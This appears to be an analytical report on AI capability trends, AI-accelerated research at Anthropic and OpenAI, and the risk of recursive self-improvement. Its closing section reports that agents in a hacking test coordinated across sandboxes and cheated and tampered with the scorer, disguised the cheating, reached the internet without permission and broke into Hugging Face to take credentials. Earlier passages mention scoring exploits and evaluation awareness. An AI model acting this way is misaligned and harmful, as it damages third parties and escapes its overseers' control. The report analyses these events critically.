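From GPT-4 to Mythos Preview, the horizon rose at least 270-fold in about three years, which is eight doublings, or one every four to five months. METR originally estimated one doubling every seven months for models released since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which added longer tasks, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and later estimates are about four months. The horizon grows about 3-fold a year with a seven-month doubling time, 8-fold with four months and 17-fold with 89 days.

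Agents improved faster than even a METR researcher expected. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, which she published in early 2026, explains that the trend up to 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours at the end of 2026. She already considered her forecasts for software much too conservative. Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours that spring.

However, the same proportional increase in time horizon can represent more progress at some task lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take humans 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30, while difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes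 to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. On this analysis, the recent acceleration is more impressive than it looks on the chart, because models took about 21 months to make the easier increase and then made the harder one in about a year.

The individual figures are much less certain than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human times and found that doubling times moved by less than 10%, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If all the human times are too long by the same proportion, every horizon shrinks by that proportion and the trend stays the same. ErnestScribbler couldn't check whether METR had used stronger programmers for the harder tasks, which would make the trend wrong.

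The main problem in testing the newest models is a shortage of tasks that they fail. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Mythos Preview's result of "at least 16 hours" therefore reflects the limit of the tests and doesn't show whether progress had sped up or slowed down.

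Cheating makes the measurement even less certain. Suppose an agent attempts ten eight-hour tasks. It completes three without cheating, passes four by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if METR discards those attempts. The 50% horizon could therefore be below, above or exactly eight hours. In June 2026 METR gave three values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored cheating, and did not regard them as robust.

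In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that we have no figures for 95% or 99%. This is a fair complaint about anyone who treats the chart as a measure of reliability. METR explains that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more very short tasks, and that the result would depend heavily on any faulty ones. Extending the curve for Opus 4.5 to 99% gives a horizon of about seven seconds. That isn't a believable measurement, but it shows that the 50% horizon is a poor guide to the length of task a model can complete reliably.

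The 80% horizon has also risen, from 27 minutes for Opus 4.5 to about four hours for Mythos Preview a few months later, according to Naam's November 2026 essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Between the two measurements, METR changed its tasks and corrected an error in its analysis, so part of the rise may not be real. Even so, a four-hour horizon at 80% is hard to reconcile with the claim that agents can do only short tasks reliably.

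### Longer and less tidy tests

On 20 November 2026, METR replaced its old chart with results from longer and more open-ended tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding.

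One of the new tasks was to design an evaluation of AI systems. METR's researchers, who do this work daily, scored the designs and considered none of them useful. They still rated the designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, so the bar must have been lower than real usefulness. The improvement over the year is probably more informative than either rating. In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

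METR has also included this kind of judgment in tests of unreleased models. Before Anthropic released Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days to test it on five tasks, which included speeding up the training of a small language model on a limited budget and assessing conceptual arguments.

METR compared agents with people by cost in an experiment on speeding up a small model's training, which Cunningham and colleagues also discuss. The experiment used the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two through 82 successive improvements to the code. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports METR's estimate that each further 1% cost about $2,500 in human labour. METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each to continue from an advanced version of the code.

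The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 improved the speed by about 1% and 1.5%. Above a budget of about $3,300, people were cheaper than the best model, though the cost of human work is a rough guess based on two contributors' memories and a model's estimates. The project's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable in principle, but many weren't very original. The agents did not lack time or money, so their small gains are evidence that they ran short of good ideas.

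### Real work inside companies

Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's original results are almost no evidence of whether AI can replace professionals. Software scores every task, agents rarely have to economise on a limited resource, and few tasks penalise mistakes. METR itself acknowledged that its tasks differ from real work in these ways, and its later work supports the concern. One study listed in METR's *Notes* found that the maintainers of software projects would reject about half of the agents' code changes that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. Witkin's conclusion is too strong, since a 12-hour programming task is still long even if software marks the result, but a high score doesn't establish that an agent could do an employee's job.

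These objections apply less to data from real work inside AI companies. In September 2026 OpenAI published figures on how often its agents succeeded at research tasks of different lengths between January and July. By Naam's reading, the 80% horizon stayed near 15 minutes while the models improved. After OpenAI extended the series in November, Naam estimated the horizon at about 16 minutes, with an adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. Similar data from Google gave a horizon of about nine minutes.

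Naam compares these figures with what METR's chart would predict from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The prediction for OpenAI was nearly nine hours, 33 times the actual figure, and the prediction for Google was 41 times the actual figure. He also argues that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the chart implied. If he is right, people who expect autonomous research soon are extrapolating from the wrong kind of task.

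Much of the gap may arise because OpenAI and METR base task lengths on the times of different kinds of people. Naam notes that a specialist may finish a task up to ten times faster than METR's contractors. If OpenAI's lengths refer to such specialists, its 16 minutes could equal 160 minutes on METR's scale, and the gap would shrink from 33-fold to about threefold. The possible errors in METR's human times could account for much of the rest.

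The slow growth is harder to explain this way. OpenAI's researchers may have given their agents harder jobs as the models got better. If they delegated only routine 15-minute jobs in January, but by July also delegated confusing ones that took just as long, the success rate at 15 minutes could have stayed the same even though the agents had improved a great deal. METR's fixed set of tasks avoids this problem but leaves out most of the confusion of real research. Naam's reading is therefore good evidence that agents still needed frequent help in mid-2026, but weaker evidence that they had stopped improving.

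Agents also fell short in tests of office work. Epoch AI tried six models on tasks its own staff needed done. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of them, not even the two that top Epoch's Capabilities Index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. These models were among the newest available in late 2026, so their age doesn't explain the failures.

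OpenAI's own results for the same Astra model are more favourable. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that, on a test of finding figures in real spreadsheets and reports, the model answered 62.5% of questions correctly on all five attempts. If every question were equally hard, this would mean a score of about 91% on a single attempt. An analyst who got one answer in eleven wrong would need close supervision, although a fast and cheap assistant with the same error rate could still be very useful. Some tests now also penalise errors, which METR's original tasks rarely did. In one legal test, an invented citation reduces the submission's score to zero on the main measure.

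### Research questions with no answer key

The most detailed test of independent research comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. They chose this method, which they call a shadow evaluation, so that the answers wouldn't be online and the judges would understand the questions deeply.

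One paper was about how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how well people can control them. The other was about how to detect when new tables of data differ too much from those a model was built to handle. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold, with $3,000 for model calls and additional credit for chips. It could search the web, start other agents and ask AI reviewers for criticism. It had five days, which the researchers extended to six when the first drafts fell short.

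The agents handled the engineering without human help, apart from a bug in OpenClaw that the researchers had to fix. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, and ran hundreds of experiments and checks. Kirgis and colleagues had asked a group of their co-authors for predictions beforehand. Nine of the eleven who answered this question wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, which was the old objection about long tasks.

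The authors nevertheless rejected both papers:

| Criterion | Personas paper | Data-tables paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

Early on, both agents proposed ideas much like those the human authors had first considered, then abandoned the most ambitious ones after weak experiments on small or artificial datasets. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried a few signals from inside its model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

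The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, but the criticism didn't fix either project. In fifteen rounds of revision, the reviewer built into the scaffold never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the same objections as the human authors, but mixed the fatal ones with minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They didn't go back and try a different idea, though each had used less than half of its budget for model calls. They also ignored instructions on how long to explore, and their papers exceeded the NeurIPS page limit, for which the conference would have rejected them without review.

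The agents lacked the judgment to tell which failures should end an idea and which only called for a better experiment. However, Kirgis and colleagues found no cases of agents hiding failures or falsifying data, and the agents gave up attractive claims when their experiments contradicted them. The agents also produced a few minor findings that interested the researchers.

The verdicts call for caution because two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own ways of answering the questions. Bias is unlikely to explain the verdicts, though, because the agents' own reviewer also rejected the papers. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different scaffold, OpenAI's own Codex, nearly all the same failures appeared. They plan to test stronger models, such as Claude Opus 5, but have not yet reported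 results.

It is also unclear how long this weakness will last. If AI reviewers can recognise good research, companies could use their verdicts as a reward in training, much as they use software tests to train models to code. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't establish whether AI reviewers can do this, because both papers were bad, and a reviewer that rejects everything would have rejected them just as one with excellent judgment would.

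### Which version of the objection survives

By spring 2026, agents were completing programming tasks that take people a working day or more, and Opus 4.8 managed the practical side of a research project for six days. The blanket claim that agents can't do long tasks is therefore out of date. Agents also catch and fix most of their mistakes, so the 37% calculation probably overstates how often they fail.

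The two papers, the NanoGPT experiment and METR's evaluation-design task all support a narrower claim, that agents do not reliably choose good research directions or recognise when to abandon them. The first two used models that companies have since replaced. More time alone does not fix this, because an agent that has settled on a poor idea can use another week to run more experiments on it, and each one may work as planned.

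For step 1 of the argument, this is an obstacle to an AI system building its successor without people. It is a much smaller obstacle to people using agents to speed up progress, because a researcher can choose the direction in an hour and leave days of engineering to agents. It also matters less for improvements with a clear numerical target, such as the speed of training code in Karpathy's autoresearch. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much of frontier AI development has such a target. METR's estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic was for research that people still direct, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

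## How far AI speeds up AI research inside the companies

If people choose the direction and agents do the engineering, research can speed up well before any AI system can run a project alone. Outside tests can't measure that speedup. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark that gives a system the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. Systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. They can evidently do part of a researcher's job, but the test doesn't measure how much sooner a company gets a better model by using them. The direct evidence comes from inside the companies, and until late 2026 nearly all of it came from companies measuring themselves.

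### What the companies count

Anthropic says Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged (accepted into its shared codebase) in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. This figure doesn't measure who decided what the code should do. If an engineer spends a morning working out how a training run should recover from a fault and then has Claude write the 500 lines of code, all 500 count as Claude's.

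In September Anthropic published a figure that comes closer to measuring research. It said Claude "leads" 26% of its model research and development, up from close to zero in February, meaning that Claude can complete most of a task "end-to-end from a high-level prompt" under human supervision. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, about 90% of the work involved "collaboration", in which Claude does large pieces under close human direction. The 90% presumably includes the 26%, since the two add up to more than 100%. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at the company in August.

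One reason for caution is that Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Another is that the share of tasks AI leads doesn't measure its share of progress. Suppose people lead 100 projects, and agents then make it easy to run 35 routine jobs that nobody would have bothered with before. If every project and job counts equally, AI now leads 35 of 135, or 26%, although people still lead everything they led before. The rise from almost nothing in six months is still good evidence that agents can do more than they could in February, because the company had the same reasons to delegate work then.

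OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. People still had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. This helps reconcile the announcement with Naam's estimate of a 16-minute horizon at OpenAI, since an agent with help can finish much longer jobs than one working alone. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

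### From lines of code to progress

Anthropic also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but its research did not necessarily speed up as much. Even if AI made coding instantaneous, a researcher who spends half her week coding could at most double her research output. If she merged eight times as much code, she would be using at least four times as much code per result.

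Anthropic ran into this limit itself. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that once Claude was producing so much code, human review became the slowest part of the process. The company called this a textbook case of Amdahl's law, which is what computer engineers call this kind of limit.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work backwards from the eightfold figure to the output of each researcher. He assumed that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, and tried several standard economic models. All of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. A simple calculation of this type treats research as a product of two ingredients:

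output = code^a × (other work)^(1−a)

Here *a* is the weight of coding in research. If the other work stays the same and the amount of code rises eightfold, research output rises by a factor of 8^a.

| Weight of coding, *a* | Output if all the new code is as useful as the old | Output if half of it is padding |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 1/3 | 2.0 times | 1.6 times |
| 1/5 | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |

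The assumption about quality therefore matters a lot, and agents can easily write more code than a job needs. Kwa said that others at METR disagreed with his conclusion, and that Claude had checked his mathematics but no second person had. His estimate is a reasonable argument that the gain is not trivial, but it is too sensitive to its assumptions to establish a doubling.

In a 2025 trial, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers do 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI. They had expected it to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

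The slowdown result is out of date because the developers were using AI tools from early 2025. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) discusses newer data on how AI accelerates developers, but by then the experiment had become difficult to run because many developers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without AI. They held back some of the tasks on which AI helped most, which would make the measured benefit too small. The trial's other finding, that people can be badly wrong about whether AI is helping them, is less dated and is relevant to most of the evidence that companies have published since.

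METR (2026) later surveyed 349 technical workers. Their median estimates were that AI made them 3 times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR asked. METR expects speed to overstate value, presumably in part because people use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped. Looking back to March 2025, around the time of the trial that found a slowdown, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable. The survey and the trial covered different people, so they could both be right, but METR doubts the size of the reported gains, partly because its own staff gave lower answers.

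Anthropic's staff have reported much larger gains. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, examines the fourfold figure that Cunningham and colleagues also used. Taken literally, the figure would mean that AI is worth as much to Anthropic as having every technical employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. Redwood considers a gain of that size very unlikely.

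By October, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated their own gain at about 12 times on average in informal Slack polls. This was double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and one person's gain is not the company's. If compute doesn't also increase, a company's research could speed up much less than its employees' estimates suggest. In the production function that economists use for this problem, twelve times the research labour with the same compute raises output only 1.8-fold if ρ, which measures how easily labour can replace compute, is −1, and threefold if it is −0.2.

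### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence so far is a report that METR published on 5 November 2026. From 12 August to 29 October, its staff examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. They saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, spending on agents, internal surveys and records of research agents had done on their own. They also held about 15 interviews with key staff, according to thezvi's commentary on the report. Anthropic refused a few requests and kept some sensitive topics out of the interviews.

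METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI). An index is necessary because no single test works for both old and new models. Tests that were hard in 2024 are too easy by 2026, and every earlier model would have scored near zero on tests that are hard in 2026. The index gives each model an ability score C and each test a difficulty D on the same scale, using the values that best fit all the known results. Models that have taken both an older and a newer test make the two tests comparable.

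Mowshowitz's rule of thumb is that five more points roughly double a model's chance of success on a task. This can't be literally true of a model that already succeeds 60% of the time, so it makes more sense to apply the rule to the odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). In simplified form,

P(success) = 1 / (1 + 2^(−(C − D)/5))

A model succeeds half the time when its score equals the task's difficulty, 67% of the time when its score is five points higher, and 80% when it is ten points higher.

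Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This ratio compares points on a particular scale, as with chess ratings, and the odds of success on a task don't grow by the same ratio. If the models had previously gained ten points a year, their odds of success on a given task would have multiplied by 4 each year. At 19 points a year, the odds would multiply by about 14.

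Drawing also on the interviews and internal data, METR's overall judgement was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Compute was still growing and contributing to each new model, but its growth had not accelerated.

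METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but stressed that this number was very uncertain. It thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. AI contributed mostly by assisting people. METR understood that AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of training on its own, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it might do so soon.

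If AI caused 80% of the rise in pace from 1 to 1.9, other causes alone would have raised it to 1.18. AI therefore sped up progress about 1.6 times (1.9/1.18), less than the headline figure of 1.9. With the same share, AI's effect would be about 1.2 times for METR's low figure of 1.3 and about 2.1 times for its high figure of 3. These are gains over the AI assistance that Anthropic already had in 2024 and 2025, so the gain over having no AI would be somewhat larger.

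METR also looked for bottlenecks and found no significant limit in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data that would stop further progress within 12 months. Many economists expect compute to be a bottleneck. But METR's view changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it was not confident in its final view. Anthropic removed the bottleneck analysis from the public version.

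### How far to trust the estimate

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's conclusions depended on the missing material, and METR was free to disclose both the redactions and this dependence. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster.

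The second reason is plausible, since anyone worried about faster AI research would want to keep a working recipe for it secret. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from repeating the analysis, so the public report is closer to testimony from a well-placed expert than to a published experiment. METR conceded that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret some of the evidence.

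One critic has called the report "commissioned". Anthropic did invite METR in, but there is no sign that it paid for a particular answer. METR lives on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR's *Featured Research* also says it accepts no compensation for risk assessments, but discloses that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and free use of them, some of which goes to its own research and engineering. METR is not entirely independent of these companies, because free use has real value and it needs their goodwill to do such studies at all.

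The timing is another reason for suspicion, because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and investors might like to hear that its models were improving twice as fast as before. But the finding was also awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive had just called for the industry to slow down. METR's staff had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, and neither had Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. Mowshowitz recalls that Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

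The index would have weaknesses even if it were fully independent. It covers tasks that software or a language model can grade, and companies train their models heavily on such tasks. A doubled pace on the index could therefore come with a much smaller gain in the research judgement that the agents lacked in the two rejected NeurIPS papers.

The comparison also depends on the earlier pace, and METR thought Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow. If the company's normal pace was 25% higher than the index recorded for those years, the acceleration falls from 1.9 to about 1.5. METR also gave reasons the estimate might be too low, including that automating more research tasks might already be speeding up progress further.

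A year of data may also be too short to tell a faster pace from a single leap. Suppose scores used to rise ten points a year but rose 19 in the past year. The pace may have increased to 19 points a year, or one unusually good model may have added nine points to the usual ten. Both explanations fit the past year about equally well, but the first predicts a gain of 19 points next year and the second predicts ten. People who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue for a leap when Mythos appeared.

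METR could also see three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October, and these continued the steeper line. The estimate was about 1.7 in the system card (the technical report that accompanies a release) for Haiku 5.5, and it rose to 1.9 when recent internal models were included. The case for a lasting change of pace therefore depends on a few models, most of which outsiders couldn't test at the time. Anthropic has since released a version of one of them as Mythos 5.2. In that model's system card, the company accepts that a change of slope now fits the scores better than the single leap it had reported earlier.

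### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary safety rules, includes a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. Anthropic crosses the threshold if it observes or expects progress at about twice the normal rate. People disagreed for most of 2026 about whether it had.

In its February risk report, Anthropic relied partly on a survey of staff who used its models. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The sample was small, the questions were crude, and METR's earlier work had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it by itself. That objection now looks correct, since the later speed-up came mostly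 from AI helping people.

In its next risk report, published in August, Anthropic again rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less confidence because its models had outgrown its best task-based tests, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled its speed. METR later reviewed the public report, a private version and other internal data, and found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

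The published estimates rose quickly after that:

| Source | Estimated speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's risk report, August | Significant, but less than 2 times |
| Opus 5.5 system card, September | At least 1.5 times |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times |
| METR, 5 November | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Mythos 5.2 system card, November | 1.88 times (1.62 to 2.28) |

The rows do not all measure the same thing, and part of the increase comes from adding new models to the data. But conclusions from August and September that the company had seen no sustained doubling are out of date.

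When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, it still said that using the model internally did not double the pace of its research. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (thezvi), Mowshowitz objects that the company could not be confident of this, because 32 of its 100 refits of the trend gave a factor of 2 or more. He is right that it could not be confident, but the trend includes progress from every cause, while Anthropic's claim was about its AI's contribution. If METR's 80% is roughly correct, that contribution was closer to 1.6 times, and the company's best guess for the present was defensible.

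The policy also covers what Anthropic expects. A day after the release, the company updated its share prospectus to disclose that it had determined the threshold was met, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The prospectus and the system card are therefore compatible, but anyone who read only the system card would have got the wrong impression. Ajeya Cotra of METR had already written, after reading her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, that the threshold seemed to have been crossed.

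Mowshowitz also finds it plausible that Anthropic weakened the released model to stay below the line, because the early version that METR tested was stronger at AI research. The only public evidence for this is that difference, which could have other causes. METR considered it unlikely that even the early version could fully automate Anthropic's research. Anthropic had told METR that the model solved a clear majority of a set of research tasks, each representing about a month of unpublished academic work.

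### Why one doubling does not show a loop

Compounding, step 2 of the argument, requires each gain to make further gains easier or larger. A single doubling of pace is what compounding would look like at first, but it is also what we would expect from a useful tool that everyone at a company adopts within a year. Three invented futures begin with the same two figures:

| Pace of progress | Before | Now | A year later | Two years later |
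|---|---|---|---|---|
| A one-time gain | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A gain that fades | 1 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| A gain that compounds | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

METR's measurement stops at the second column of numbers, so it can't distinguish between these futures.

The doubling also cannot show whether the acceleration is self-sustaining in Cunningham and colleagues' sense, because Anthropic's training compute was still growing. Nobody has observed what happens to the pace when that growth stops, and a company has little reason to stop it as a test.

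A company could get better evidence by repeating the swap test, used on self-editing agents, with its research staff. Over several generations of models, Anthropic could give one team an older model and a comparable team a newer one, keep their compute equal, and measure each team's progress. This would be expensive, but Anthropic already collects much of the necessary data, and McCandlish has promised a report with the company's own analysis.

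The writer Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extended Anthropic's data on automation and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The projection assumes that the remaining research will be about as easy to hand over as the first quarter of the work. Companies delegate the easiest work first, and agents are still poor at choosing research directions, so the last quarter will probably be much harder. But Anthropic doesn't need full automation to keep accelerating. METR judged that the lack of obvious bottlenecks left a significant risk of even faster progress, and the public evidence doesn't rule that out.

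### Checking research at twice the speed

Step 3 is the claim that gains will come faster than people can check them. One early sign of this is that human reviewers became the slowest part of coding at Anthropic. If agents write eight times as much code and the number of reviewers stays the same, each reviewer has to check eight times as much, let other agents do some of the checking, or delay the work. Delay is the safe option, but a company racing its competitors will be tempted by the other two because they are faster.

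Testing whole models has also become harder. The August report already lacked task-based tests that its models could fail. Suspicion of being evaluated appeared more often in the output of Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which share an underlying model, than in that of any other recent Claude model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic admits this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Anthropic also assesses the model by monitoring it during training and studying its internal workings.

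METR's assessment took eleven weeks with unusual access, and Anthropic appears to have finished training two more frontier models in roughly the same period. An outside review of that depth can show how fast a company was progressing, but at this pace it will usually be finished after the next model exists. Anthropic warned investors in the November prospectus that it had failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened, and might do so again.

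## Harm by autonomous agents, in incidents and in tests

Faster AI research does harm only if the resulting systems can do serious damage or help people do it, which is step 4 of the argument. ChaosGPT, whose user told it to wipe out humanity, only ran web searches and posted hostile tweets. In 2026, agents with far more ordinary goals broke into the computers of real organisations. No published account of these cases reports a physical injury or describes an agent that was improving itself at the time.

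### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, while taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. Each agent worked in a sandbox (an isolated virtual computer) and had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it left off the safeguards it puts on released products. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

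*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises METR and Redwood Research's examination of about 1,300 transcripts from 7 to 13 July. One agent concluded that it could not solve its task legitimately and set up a message board that agents in other sandboxes could read. About 1,200 agents eventually used it. Within four hours they found a way to cheat on any task in the test, and they then spent days trying to disguise the cheating. They had read the published paper on ExploitGym and wrongly inferred that the automatic scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating.

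The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort, and about 700 agents joined it. In their written reasoning, they most often said they wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make the check they were worried about, so the attack gained them nothing. In July, OpenAI (2026) gave the first public explanation, a simpler one in which models "hyperfocused" on finding a solution took it from Hugging Face's database. Some agents did look for answers there, but most already had one.

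The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained access credentials and a limited amount of private data. The only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed connected to ExploitGym or a related test, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with public models or datasets, though the company had to rebuild servers and replace credentials. The agents also used four accounts on other online services and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

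Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff instead used an open-weight model on their own computers. OpenAI noticed odd activity in its systems only on 19 July. According to Willison (2026), *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the stolen credentials and heard that it already had.

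OpenAI had missed several warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. In early July, heavy agent activity crashed the internal software that hosted the board. Staff rebuilt the software, which happened to erase the board, and testing resumed before the people in charge understood what the agents had been doing. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too favourable, because the company had improved the system using what it learned from this incident.

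### Why the agents went so far

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up on a task that seemed impossible, and those that reasoned longest tended to try the riskiest strategies.

Training probably contributed. During one of the training runs used to produce the research model, attempts to find hidden files and probe the surrounding systems became more common, and the training process rewarded some of them. Agents also sent each other more unauthorised messages. This fits Christiano's argument that companies teach models to cheat by rewarding high scores, although OpenAI says only that the rewarded behaviour "may have contributed".

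Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting credentials, access and information that might help the group. Omohundro and Bostrom had predicted that agents would pursue such intermediate goals whatever their final aim, and this is one of the clearest examples outside a designed experiment. However, the agents collected these things only for a test, and there is no evidence that any of them sought lasting power. Greenblatt reports that they seldom seemed motivated to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer.

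Some other agents wrote that the attack was unethical and left, and one rejected a proposal to email a dataset's owner under a pretext. But an agent that had hesitated to run unauthorised code changed course when another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. Amodei had hoped that a model's competing scruples might stop a dangerous plan, and they did stop some individual agents, but not the group. Even if 1,200 agents each had a 95% chance of refusing, about 60 would still take part.

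The research model's weights did not change during the test, but the group became more capable because agents could save discoveries on the message board and build on them, much as Voyager did with its skill library in Minecraft. Similar boards had appeared earlier, in training runs, but the weight changes in those runs came from OpenAI's ordinary training process.

### OpenAI's training pauses

After the July attack, OpenAI locked away the research model and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to release. As of 26 August, it was still holding back its largest planned training run. The company also moved staff to safety work, isolated its sandboxes more strictly and required monitoring of agents' reasoning in more of its training and testing.

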